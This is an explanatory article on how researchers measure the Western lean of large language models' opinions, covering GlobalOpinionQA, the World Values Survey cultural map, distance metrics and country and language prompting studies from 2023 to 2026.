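# The Western Lean of Large Language Models and the Shortage of Non-English Opinion Data

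## What does it mean to say that a language model leans Western?

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions and write in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. People ask these systems about values and opinions as well as facts. The Western lean is the models' tendency to answer questions of value and opinion more like people in the United States and other Western countries than like people elsewhere. Measuring it requires records of what people in many countries think. Such records are scarce outside English, so any study of the lean must also examine what data exists.

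Interviewers for the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of beliefs, ask people whether employers should put the country's own people ahead of immigrants when jobs are scarce. King's College London's *UK attitudes to immigration* (2023) compares the answers in 24 countries. The share who agree is 11% in Sweden, 27% in Germany, 45% in the United States, 80% in Nigeria and 96% in Egypt. The question has no correct answer, and any answer a chatbot gives will be closer to opinion in some of these countries than in others.

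In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues put a large set of such questions to a model made by Anthropic, their employer. One question asked people to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. Among Americans, 41.2% chose the economy, compared with 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians. The model gave that option a probability of 1.35%, which is far from both the American and Russian figures but closer to the American one. A model can therefore lean Western, in the sense of being closer to Western publics than to others, without sharing the views of any Western public.

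### Knowledge, values and the assumed country

Writers on culture and language models sometimes mean different things by Western bias. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) defines it as a tendency to default to Western "values, norms, entities, and practices", which covers both a view about divorce and the dishes and first names in a story. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) treats cultural knowledge and values separately. There is good reason to separate them, and to distinguish both from the country a model assumes when nobody has named one.

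A language model can know a local fact and still assume a Western one. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. It answered orange, as an American would. When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered green. Across tests in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, most models did better on an English question that mentioned where the user lived than on the same question in the local language with no country mentioned, usually by more than ten percentage points. A test that always names the country would not detect this default.

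*Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tests which country's answer models give when a question doesn't name a country. It put 44 questions whose correct answer depends on the country, such as when the tax year ends, to 32 models in 12 languages. In the 11 languages other than English, an average of 50% of replies included the American answer. Coincidence would account for 26%, since countries share some answers. The 50% also sounds worse than it is because 17.5% of replies gave the correct local answer and added the American one. In 6.5%, the American answer replaced the local one.

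Models sometimes assume a country other than the United States, depending on the language of the prompt. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven American and Chinese models 60 short prompts about public rules, on topics like unemployment insurance, in English and in Mandarin. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5% of their replies to English prompts and China's rules in 53.3% of their replies to Chinese prompts. All seven models showed this pattern, regardless of their country of origin. Someone in California who is more comfortable writing in Chinese may therefore get an explanation of China's rules instead of the American ones they need.

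That is a bad outcome, but a lawyer can point out the mistake. The Western lean itself concerns values. No reference book settles how far adult children owe obedience to their parents, so a model's answer can't be marked wrong in the same way. Mor-Lan and colleagues say that their test does not measure values, and a high score would not show that a model's opinions resemble anyone's in particular. A model could know every Nigerian public holiday, assume Nigeria whenever a Nigerian writes to it, and still give advice on marriage that few Nigerians would give.

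### Western, American, English-speaking

Durmus and colleagues define the West as Europe, the United States, Canada and Australasia, together with the norms, customs and political systems those places share. Many studies use a narrower-sounding label, WEIRD (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic). Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan introduced it in *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010) to criticise their own field. They cited a count showing that about 96% of the people studied in leading psychology journals between 2003 and 2007 came from Western industrialised countries, which hold 12% of the world's population, and that 68% came from the United States alone. Psychologists were drawing conclusions about all humans from this group, and the review found that the group was at the extreme end of the human range on many measures, from visual illusions to ideas of fairness.

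Researchers have since applied the label to language models. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs Be WEIRD?*, scored five models by how closely their answers to the World Values Survey matched those of WEIRD countries. The label is convenient, but its five adjectives do not always apply together. Japan, for example, is educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, but not Western.

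Calling a model "Western", "American" or "English-speaking" makes three separate claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. On the question about scarce jobs, 66% of Italians agree, which puts Italy nearer to China (74%) than to the United States or Germany. A model that matched American opinion on that question would therefore differ from a good part of the West. Agreement also varies widely among countries where English is spoken, from 30% in the United Kingdom to 37% in Canada, 50% in Australia and 80% in Nigeria, where it is the official language. Because of such differences, Henrich and colleagues compared Western societies with other industrialised ones, and then separately compared Americans with other Westerners. The country a model assumes when asked in English also seems to be the United States, rather than English-speaking countries in general. When Mor-Lan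 and colleagues asked their questions in English, American answers were over-represented, and Australian, New Zealand and South African answers came up less often than they should have.

Even within a single country, opinion varies by year and by generation, so "British opinion" is an average over people who disagree, taken in a particular year. In Great Britain, the share of people who agreed that employers should favour the native-born fell from 65% in 2009 to 29% in 2022. In 2022, 38% of the generation born before 1945 agreed, compared with 23% of the youngest adults.

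### How a model comes by its answers

Developers make a language model in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict each fragment from the text before it. The result is a base model, which assigns probabilities to possible continuations, so researchers can say that a model gives a survey option a probability of 1.35%. A base model will continue any text, but it makes a poor assistant and may well respond to a question with more questions.

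Fine-tuning turns a pretrained model into something people can use. Developers first train it on examples of requests with good replies, which is called instruction tuning. Then they collect preference data by having people compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one, and they adjust the model to make replies of the preferred kind more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some developers also have a model judge replies against written principles, so people need to make fewer comparisons. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional AI. Developers also train newer models at length on tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result.

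Opinions can enter a model at any of these points, from the people who write the text, write the examples, choose between replies, or draft the principles. Durmus and colleagues tested a model whose pre-training text was mostly English. The people who compared replies were mainly North Americans, whose demographics roughly matched the US census. The principles, however, were somewhat more international. Some drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and others encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States. The researchers wrote that they could not tell beforehand what opinions this mixture would produce.

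### Surveys and labels

To judge whose opinions a model's answers resemble, researchers need data on what people think, which they mostly take from social science surveys. One of these is the World Values Survey, which has run in waves since 1981. Studies of language models rely most on wave 7, which ran from 2017 to 2022. An international team of social scientists writes a master questionnaire in English, which had 290 questions in that wave. Survey teams in each country translate it and interview a nationally representative sample of at least 1,200 adults. The European Values Study, a sister project, shares about half of the questions, and the two together make up the Integrated Values Survey.

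The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of the shared questions to draw a cultural map of the world. One axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and a say in public decisions. The other runs from traditional values to secular-rational ones. Researchers can place a model on the map by asking it the same ten questions. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) did this with a range of models. Every model that could be placed landed in the self-expression half, including three Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba, so a Western lean is not confined to models from Western firms.

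The other main source is the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American organisation. Its staff design the questions, which cover politics, religion, media and technology, and hire local firms to do the interviews. Durmus and colleagues took 2,203 questions from Pew and 353 from the World Values Survey for their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA. Researchers usually group the respondents in such data by country, but they can also group them in other ways. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, used the World Values Survey to test whether four models answered more like women or more like men, and found a slight tilt towards women.

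Surveys record what people think about public questions, but no survey exists for most of what developers want a model to learn. For that, developers turn to annotators, people who label examples for a dataset. Some labels are close to matters of fact, such as which country's rules a reply assumes. Wang and Suresh had one annotator label all 2,520 replies this way, and a second person relabelled 150 of them as a check. If the two disagree about a reply that cites the American tax authority, one of them has probably made a mistake.

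Whether a joke is offensive is a different kind of question, because it calls for a subjective judgement on which competent people can disagree without either being mistaken. Dataset builders commonly show each example to several annotators and keep the majority's answer. Suppose three of five annotators find a remark harmless and two find it insulting. The dataset records only "harmless", so a model trained on it learns nothing about the other two answers. If the three grew up in one country and the two in another, the dataset presents a difference between countries as a property of the remark. Disaggregated labels keep each annotator's own answer, so later users can still see the split. If the dataset also includes information about the annotators and their standpoint, or positionality, users can see who gave which answer.

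### Why a default could matter

A handful of language models advise people in nearly every country, so their slant reaches further than that of a national newspaper, whose readers are mostly in one country and can buy a different paper. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested three of these models on ten personal dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and a conflict between a career and a parent's wishes, framed for users in ten countries. On a scale from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist), the advice averaged 0.76 points more individualist than local answers to the World Values Survey. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. For Japan, the advice was more collectivist than the survey answers.

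These figures need care because other language models did the scoring, and the study compared advice on a dilemma with survey answers on a loosely related topic, using attitudes to divorce in place of attitudes to arranged marriage. The size of the average gap depends heavily on how the two are matched. The gap for Germany was 0.68, not far below India's 0.82, so the advice was also more individualist than the German survey answers. The study covered only what the models advised, so it is not known whether the advice changed anyone's decisions about marriage.

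Worse, people may not notice the lean. They tend to trust automated suggestions to be neutral, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and a model's opinions seldom look like opinions. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether it is a good or a bad idea to ban Muslim women from wearing head scarves in public places, including schools. The model's answer was "bad idea", on the grounds that many of the women do not see the scarf as oppressive and that the state should respect people's choices. This is a position in a live political dispute, though many readers will find it merely sensible. France, itself a Western country, has taken the opposite position for its state schools.

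## How is a model's closeness to a country's opinions measured?

The usual method dates from June 2023, when Durmus and colleagues published GlobalOpinionQA. They gave multiple-choice survey questions to one model, an early relative of today's Claude, and compared its answers with those people had given in each country. Researchers still use the method, with variations, on much newer models.

Pew's questions make up 86% of the dataset. When the researchers used their model to sort the questions by topic, most fell under "politics and policy" or "regions and countries". One question asks whether the economic problems of countries like Greece and Italy threaten the respondent's own country, and another asks whether men make better business executives than women. A score averaged over the whole dataset therefore reflects opinions on politics and foreign affairs more than beliefs about family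 or religion.

### From answers to a score

A chatbot may answer a moral question with a paragraph of hedging, which is hard to compare with survey results. To avoid this, Durmus and colleagues wrote the start of the model's answer themselves. After the question and its lettered options, they added "If had to select one of the options, my answer would be" and an open bracket, so that the natural continuation was a letter. For each question, they then recorded the probability the model assigned to every letter, such as 70% for A, 20% for B and 10% for C.

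The figures for a country are simpler to calculate. If 300 of the 1,000 people who answered a question in Kenya chose option A, Kenya's share for A is 30%.

The researchers then needed a number for how far apart the two sets of percentages are, and they used the Jensen-Shannon distance. Call the model's probabilities P and the country's shares Q, and let M be the average of the two, option by option. The distance D is

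D(P, Q) = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) )

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P‖M) = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)

The sum runs over the options, and pᵢ and mᵢ are the probabilities of option i in P and M. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 when the model and the country match exactly and 1 when no option has a probability above 0 in both. Swapping P and M does not change the distance. The Kullback-Leibler divergence has no upper limit and is not symmetric. For these reasons, *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) preferred the Jensen-Shannon distance for comparing models with the labels of 100 people per example.

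Similarity is 1 minus the distance. A country's score is its average similarity to the model over the questions its people answered.

The question about a good democracy or a strong economy shows how this works. Suppose it has only two options, so everyone who did not choose the economy chose democracy. The model's probabilities are then 0.0135 for the economy and 0.9865 for democracy, and the American shares are 0.412 and 0.588. Their averages are 0.213 and 0.787. The divergence from these averages is 0.267 for the model and 0.145 for the Americans. The mean of the two divergences is 0.206, its square root is 0.454, and the similarity is about 0.55. The same calculation gives 0.49 for Turkey and 0.22 for Russia, where 83.08% chose the economy.

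The similarity between the American and Russian answers is 0.63, so Americans resemble Russians on this question more than they resemble the model. A model that gave each option 50% would score 0.92 with the United States and 0.70 with Russia. Both scores are higher than the real model's, even though this model favours neither answer. A model can therefore score high by spreading probability widely, without sharing a public's view.

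### Scores from different studies

The size of a score also depends on mathematical choices unrelated to opinion. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) subtracts the Jensen-Shannon divergence from 1, rather than its square root. Some software uses natural logarithms instead of base 2. The table applies these variants to the same answers.

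| Country | Chose "strong economy" | 1 − distance, base 2 | 1 − distance, natural logarithm | 1 − divergence, base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Turkey | 48.67% | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Russia | 83.08% | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The order of the countries stays the same here, but a reader comparing 0.79 in one paper with 0.55 in another would mistake the difference for progress. The values also depend on the choice of questions. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), which uses the base-2 distance on parts of GlobalOpinionQA, warns that its values are not comparable with those from other evaluations on the same dataset.

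Even within one study, two countries' scores may be based on different questions, because pollsters do not ask every question in every country. One subset in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* covers 560 Pew questions and 15 countries but has only 4,814 question-country pairs, so the average question has answers from fewer than nine countries. A country could score lower just because its pollsters asked more divisive questions.

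Other studies use the same basic method with adjustments. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, weights the respondents so that the sample better reflects the whole public. *CultureBank* (2024) also reports how much a model's similarity varies from country to country. It counts low variation as balance, although a model could also have low variation if it were equally far from every country's opinions.

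### Three experiments

Durmus and colleagues first asked the model the questions in the pollsters' original wording. Its answers were most similar to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. The researchers do not count South America as part of the West, so even this result does not separate Western from non-Western countries cleanly. They presented the result as a shaded world map, which shows the ranking of countries better than the size of the gaps between them.

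The researchers also shuffled the options, because models can favour an option for its place in the list, and their main conclusions largely held. When they varied how much training on human feedback the model had received, they were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions its answers resembled.

The next experiment added a country prompt, which asked how someone from a named country would answer. The researchers tried six countries and published maps for China and Russia. In both cases, the model's answers became most similar to those of the country in the prompt. If the similarity score were the only measure, adding this one sentence would seem to correct the model's Western lean.

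The individual answers are less encouraging. One question asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. Without a country prompt, the model assigned a probability of 0.8% to "morally unacceptable" and 67.3% to "depends on the situation". About 31% of both Russians and Americans call it unacceptable. When the researchers asked how a Russian would answer, the model assigned 73.9% to "morally unacceptable" and only 0.5% to "morally acceptable", which 42.1% of Russians chose. In its written explanation, the model cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality. It had stereotyped Russians and implied that they differ greatly from Americans on an answer that both publics give about equally often.

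A country prompt could also move an answer away from that country's survey results. The model mostly agreed that most people are better off in a free market economy, but when asked how someone from Turkey would respond, it mostly disagreed. Its explanation was that many Turks worry about inequality, yet a majority of Turks in the survey agreed with the statement. An average over many questions can improve while answers like this one get worse, so the researchers did not take the higher scores as proof that the model understood the countries.

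In the last experiment, the researchers used a language prompt, which put the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish and named no country. Human translations did not exist for all the questions, and Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023) lists English as the dataset's only language, so the researchers had the model translate them. Native speakers among the researchers rated a sample of 100 translated questions on a scale from 1 to 5, and the averages were 4.84 for Russian, 4.88 for Turkish and 4.62 for Chinese. Poor translation is therefore unlikely to explain the results, though a good translation can still differ from the wording that Russian or Turkish respondents heard.

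Translating the questions did not bring the model's answers closer to the opinions of people who speak that language. Its answers to questions asked in Russian still resembled opinion in the United States, Canada and some European countries more than opinion in Russia. One question asked whom the respondent would trust most to stop an army or police force from killing innocent people in another country. The model chose Russia when given a country prompt for Russia, but chose the United States when asked the same question in Russian.

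Something similar happened with a question about whether the government should be able to prevent statements that call for violent protests. In Turkey, 57% said it should. The model attributed that view to Turks when the prompt named Turkey. When the question was asked in Turkish, the model's answer supported people's right to make such statements and described free expression as a basic human right. A Turkish speaker who simply asked for an opinion would have received the second answer.

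These results came from one model in 2023, and the finding about language has not held everywhere. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used newer models and the World Values Survey's own translations and found that matching the prompt's language to the country's usually did help.

### What the score leaves out

Durmus and colleagues acknowledged that a national average hides disagreement within the country. If half of a country favours a law and half opposes it, a model that gives each side 50% gets a perfect score, even if hardly anyone there is undecided. The score also doesn't show what the model should tell either half. The researchers wrote that they did not know how to treat dissent within a country, and averaged because their comparison required it.

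The model's answers were also far more concentrated on one option than those of any country's public. With one country prompt, it put 99.1% of its probability on the answer that relations between Muslims and Westerners are generally bad. Training on human feedback tends to make models concentrate their probability on one answer in this way, so they score badly with every country where people disagree.

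Later work suggests that the probabilities of the answer letters are a poor measure of a model's information about public opinion. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) gave models the probability that a biased coin lands heads, then asked them to simulate a flip. The probabilities the models assigned to heads and tails were far from the stated ones. The models were much more accurate when the researchers asked them to write out the percentages.

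They found the same with opinions. They asked models to answer as members of particular groups, using 100 questions from GlobalOpinionQA as well as American survey questions and ratings of books. They measured error as the share of probability that would have to move to another option to match the group's answers. When they used the probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-4 assigned to the answer letters, its error was 0.550, worse than the 0.363 that would result from giving every option an equal share. When GPT-4 wrote out the percentages instead, its error fell to 0.229.

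Liu and colleagues therefore ask models to write out percentages, which also works for commercial models whose probabilities are not available. But this changes what the test measures, because a model that writes "30% agree, 70% disagree" is describing a spread of opinion, while a person who asks a chatbot about divorce usually wants one answer. Letter probabilities may exaggerate a model's distance from the public, but they may still better reflect the answer that person gets.

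Another difficulty is that pollsters wrote the questions for people. One question asks how satisfied the respondent is with the way democracy is working "in our country". The model had no country, but it chose "somewhat satisfied" and then explained that it was an AI system without opinions on the matter. Durmus and colleagues warned that answers to such questions may not measure the same thing in a model as in a person, and advised readers to interpret the results cautiously.

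Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) had used a similar method on American opinion a few months earlier, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Their dataset, OpinionQA, has 1,498 questions that Pew had put to people in the United States. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with the American public as a whole and with 60 groups within it, such as Democrats or people over 65. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. All 60 groups were closer to the public than any model was. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback leaned towards liberal, well-educated and high-income Americans, and one of them gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. A model described as close to American opinion may therefore be close to only some Americans. OpinionQA cannot detect a Western lean because it covers only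 Americans, and the researchers called for global equivalents.

Santurkar and colleagues also used a different distance, because most survey options are ordered. Suppose everyone in a country answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale that ends in "not at all". One model answers "a fair amount", the next step down, and another answers "not at all". Both models get a similarity of 0 under the Jensen-Shannon distance. The Wasserstein distance measures how many steps the answers would have to move to match the country's, so the first model scores 0.67 and the second scores 0.

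Liu and colleagues adopted this measure. To help interpret the scores, they also averaged the answers of all the countries in their data and checked how close that average came to each country. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.895 with Chile, one of its best results, but the world average was even closer to Chile. Some countries are easy to match because their people give answers that are common everywhere. This may also partly explain why South American countries ranked so high on the original map.

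## Whose values do models' survey answers resemble?

A similarity score shows how far a model's answers are from a country's, but not in which direction. A model could be far from Jordan because its answers are less religious, more tolerant of homosexuality, or more trusting of strangers. A model's position on Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map shows the direction.

### How a model gets a place on the map

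Five of the map's ten survey questions mainly determine where a country falls between survival and self-expression values. They ask how happy people are, whether they trust most other people, whether they would sign a petition, how justifiable they find homosexuality, and which national goals matter most, such as keeping order or protecting free speech. The other five mainly determine where it falls between traditional and secular-rational values. They cover the importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority, and the qualities children should learn at home, such as obedience or independence.

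Principal component analysis reduces each person's ten answers to two numbers. It uses the fact that some answers tend to go together. For example, people who say God is very important in their lives are also more likely to say abortion is never justifiable. The technique adds up each person's answers, with a weight for each question chosen to spread people out as much as possible along a single line. It then finds a second line, unrelated to the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences. A last step rotates the two lines so that each depends mostly on its own group of questions, which makes them easier to interpret.

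Because the questions use different scales, each answer a first becomes a number of standard deviations above or below the average:

z = (a − average) / standard deviation

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, used survey data from 40 countries. The average rating for the justifiability of homosexuality was 3.58 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 3.21, so an answer of 8 is 1.38 standard deviations above average. On the standard version of the map, the two weighted sums, PC1 and PC2, become coordinates as follows:

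x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A higher x means more emphasis on self-expression, and a higher y means more secular-rational values. A country's point is the average of its people's coordinates. To place a model, researchers apply the same averages and weights to its answers. They can then measure the straight-line distance between the model's point and any country's.

Placing a model on the map with countries treats its answer as if a whole country had given it. In the data from 40 countries, only about 28% of people said they trusted most others. A model that has to choose between trust and caution scores like a country where either everyone or no one trusts others. It can therefore land further out on the map than any real country, even if each of its answers is common.

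### Five GPT models

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) used the map to test OpenAI's models. The final version, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024, covers five models released between May 2020 and May 2024. These models are now old, but later work on the Western lean often starts from these results.

The comparison between the models and 107 countries and territories used Integrated Values Survey data from 2005 to 2022. Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, all with Muslim majorities, were excluded because each lacked valid answers to at least one of the ten questions. Daryani and colleagues found a similar pattern in their data, where the missing answers were mostly to morally and politically sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies. The data are therefore least complete for the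 kinds of country whose values tend to be furthest from the models'.

Tao and colleagues told each model to answer as "an average human being". To check that the result did not depend on this wording, they also tried nine alternatives, such as "a typical person" and "a world citizen", on every model except GPT-3, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The instructions named no country and did not ask for the model's own opinion, so the results show how a model answers on behalf of people in general.

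The models' answers resembled those of people in rich, mostly northern European countries. GPT-4o was closest to Finland, at a distance of 0.20, and Andorra, at 0.21. GPT-4-turbo was closest to the Netherlands, Switzerland and Iceland, and GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden, Norway and Denmark. GPT-4 was closest to Australia, Iceland and New Zealand, though all three were at least 0.86 away. The United States was not among the three closest countries for any of the four models. All four were furthest from Jordan, at distances between 4.10 and 5.14, and Libya, Tunisia and Ghana were also among the most distant.

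*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* gives the average position of the GPT models in this study as (3.35, 0.50), which is far towards self-expression but only slightly secular. The models it placed itself in 2026 are in the same self-expression half of the map. The five GPT models differed more from one another on the traditional to secular-rational axis, with no trend over time. They consistently favoured self-expression, but their answers on religion, family and authority varied, so the map does not show that they share Western values in general. The two axes together also account for only 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions, so a model could have the same position as Finland and still disagree with Finns about many things.

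Tao and colleagues then added a country prompt, asking each model to answer as an average person born and living in a particular country. They repeated this for all 107 countries and territories.

| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Share of countries where the distance fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
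| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The prompt helped in most cases, and it reduced the average distance more for the three newer models. For Jordan, it cut GPT-4o's distance from 4.10 to 0.36. But for between 19% and 29% of countries, depending on the model, it either didn't improve the match or made it worse. Some of the worst results were for countries that GPT-4o had matched well by default. Naming Finland in the prompt raised the distance from 0.20 to 2.43, and the distances for Switzerland, Luxembourg and Andorra also rose by about two points. GPT-4o's unprompted closeness to Finland therefore can't have come from an accurate picture of Finns, because the model gave quite different answers when asked to answer as a Finn.

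### A test with many more questions

With only ten questions, a different selection might produce different neighbours. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) used far more of the World Values Survey. Joseph Henrich, who had helped introduce the WEIRD label in 2010, was a co-author. The study compared one GPT model, which *Measuring the Machine* (2026) identifies as GPT-3.5, with 94,278 people in 65 nations on 262 variables. It sampled 1,000 answers from the model to each question so that the answers would vary, as they do in a national sample.

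Across all the variables, GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay. The next closest group included Canada, Great Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away. Tao and colleagues had found GPT-3.5-turbo, a model of the same generation, closest to Sweden. In both studies the nearest countries are mainly Western, but which Western country comes first depends on the questions and the method.

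In the main analysis, the researchers first calculated how strongly GPT's average answers correlated with those of each nation's people across all the variables. They then compared these results with an existing index of cultural distance from the United States, which was available for 49 nations. The more a nation differed culturally from the United States, the less GPT's answers tended to resemble those of its people, with a correlation of −0.70. Squaring the correlation gives 0.49, so cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation between nations in their similarity to GPT.

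Wealth predicted the similarity at least as well. The similarity had a correlation of 0.85 with both income per person and the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, health and education, and 0.69 with the share of people who use the internet. Rich countries are also more likely to be Western and to produce a lot of online text, so these figures can't show whether the model leans towards countries that are rich, Western or well represented online.

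Atari and colleagues also tested GPT on tasks that don't involve opinions. In one, people see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and choose the two that belong together. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while hair and shampoo are used together. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair words by category. GPT did too, and its results were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. This makes it less likely that the lean comes only from political or moral views that a developer trained into the model.

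In other respects, GPT did not resemble any human population. The researchers identified the main dimensions on which nations differ, and GPT was an outlier on two of the first four. As with the GlobalOpinionQA scores, being closest to Americans did not make its answers typical of them.

### Estimates of other people's morals

Another task in *Which Humans?* asked GPT to list ten ways in which an average person might complete the sentence "I am...". GPT mostly listed personal traits, as people in WEIRD societies tend to do when describing themselves, and listed fewer family ties or social roles. This shows how the model represents other people rather than how it answers for itself. A model could give very liberal answers of its own and still describe conservative Moroccans accurately.

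Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, studied such estimates on a much larger scale. Atari worked on both projects, so they are not entirely independent. The researchers asked models to estimate the moral values of people in 48 nations and compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 respondents. Their paper, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026.

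The respondents had completed a questionnaire on six kinds of moral concern: care for others, equality, proportionality (the idea that rewards should match merit), loyalty, authority and purity. According to Dolan (2026) in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*, the researchers asked several versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to predict how the average person in each country would rate the same statements from one to five. They asked each question ten times and collected 103,680 answers. They ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

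The models made their largest errors for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. They overestimated overall moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate concern with care and authority in Western nations. They underestimated concern with equality and purity in most nations, particularly less Westernised ones.

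The models overestimated how morally concerned Westerners say they are. If they had simply treated Western values as universal, their estimates for the West should have been about right. The researchers compare this to a human bias in which people exaggerate the good qualities of groups like their own and underrate those of outsiders. A model has no group of its own, so it more likely learned the pattern from text written by people who have this bias.

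The respondents took the survey online and may be more educated and internationally connected than their compatriots. The researchers adjusted the data for age and sex, but that doesn't fully make the sample representative. They also surveyed 4,666 more people in nine non-English-speaking countries, in languages including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and questioned the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated moral concern in the non-Western countries. The researchers found the same pattern in a third comparison, which used a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries.

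### Models from 2026

Most of the models in these studies are at least two years old. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models, and both still found signs of the Western lean.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, gave 101 questions based on the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They first asked in English without naming a country, then compared the answers with those of 13 groups of respondents, such as Arabic speakers in Egypt and Spanish speakers in Mexico. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average gap ranged from 0.31 for Claude to 0.37 for Gemini. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since a single answer cannot match everyone in a group that disagrees.

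The researchers also asked the models to predict how a person from each country would answer. This narrowed the average gap for all four models, from 0.34 to 0.27 for GPT-5.4 but only from 0.31 to 0.29 for Claude. The gap shrank most for Jordan in three of the models, and Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia also ranked high. People in these countries clearly differ from the models' default answers on matters such as religion. The gap can shrink a lot only where the default answers were far off, so these results suggest that the newer models' defaults are still furthest from many of the same countries. The evidence is indirect because the improvement also depends on how much a model knows about a country.

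Daryani and colleagues tested even later models, namely Qwen3.6-Plus, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Like Zewail and colleagues, they asked the models to estimate other people's answers, in this case how people in each of 40 countries would answer the cultural map's ten questions. Their map uses smaller units than Tao's, and the average country lies 0.40 from the map's centre.

When the researchers named the country, the models' estimates were fairly accurate, with average errors between 0.15 and 0.24. When they asked only about "a population of adults", the models' answers were an average of 0.49 to 0.62 away from the 40 countries. Placing this population at the centre of the map would have given a smaller average distance, 0.40. The models' answers for people in general are therefore well away from the middle of the 40 countries, though the distances don't show in which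 direction.

In their estimates for named countries, three of the four models placed countries too far towards self-expression, by 0.04 for Claude, 0.09 for GPT and 0.12 for Qwen. Gemini showed no such error. The three errors are small on a map of this size, and Qwen, the only Chinese-made model of the four, had the largest.

Outdated information does not explain these errors. When the researchers named no year, a model's answers about a country best matched a survey that was on average between 4.5 and 7 years older than the latest one. But most of the countries had moved towards self-expression during the two decades of surveys, so outdated information should have led the models to place them too far towards survival values. The models instead placed them too far towards self-expression.

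### Countries that don't fit

Across these tests, models' unprompted answers are closest to those of people in rich Western democracies and furthest from those in poorer and more religious countries, mostly in Africa, the Middle East and parts of Asia. But a European country can be about as far from a model as a Middle Eastern one. GPT-4's distance was 4.17 from Moldova and 4.19 from Jordan.

Some Latin American countries are closer to the models than a simple split between the West and the rest of the world would suggest. Uruguay was next to the United States in the study by Atari and colleagues. On Tao's map, it was a distance of about 1.57 from GPT-4o, compared with 2.42 for the average country. Durmus and colleagues also found some South American countries among those most similar to their model.

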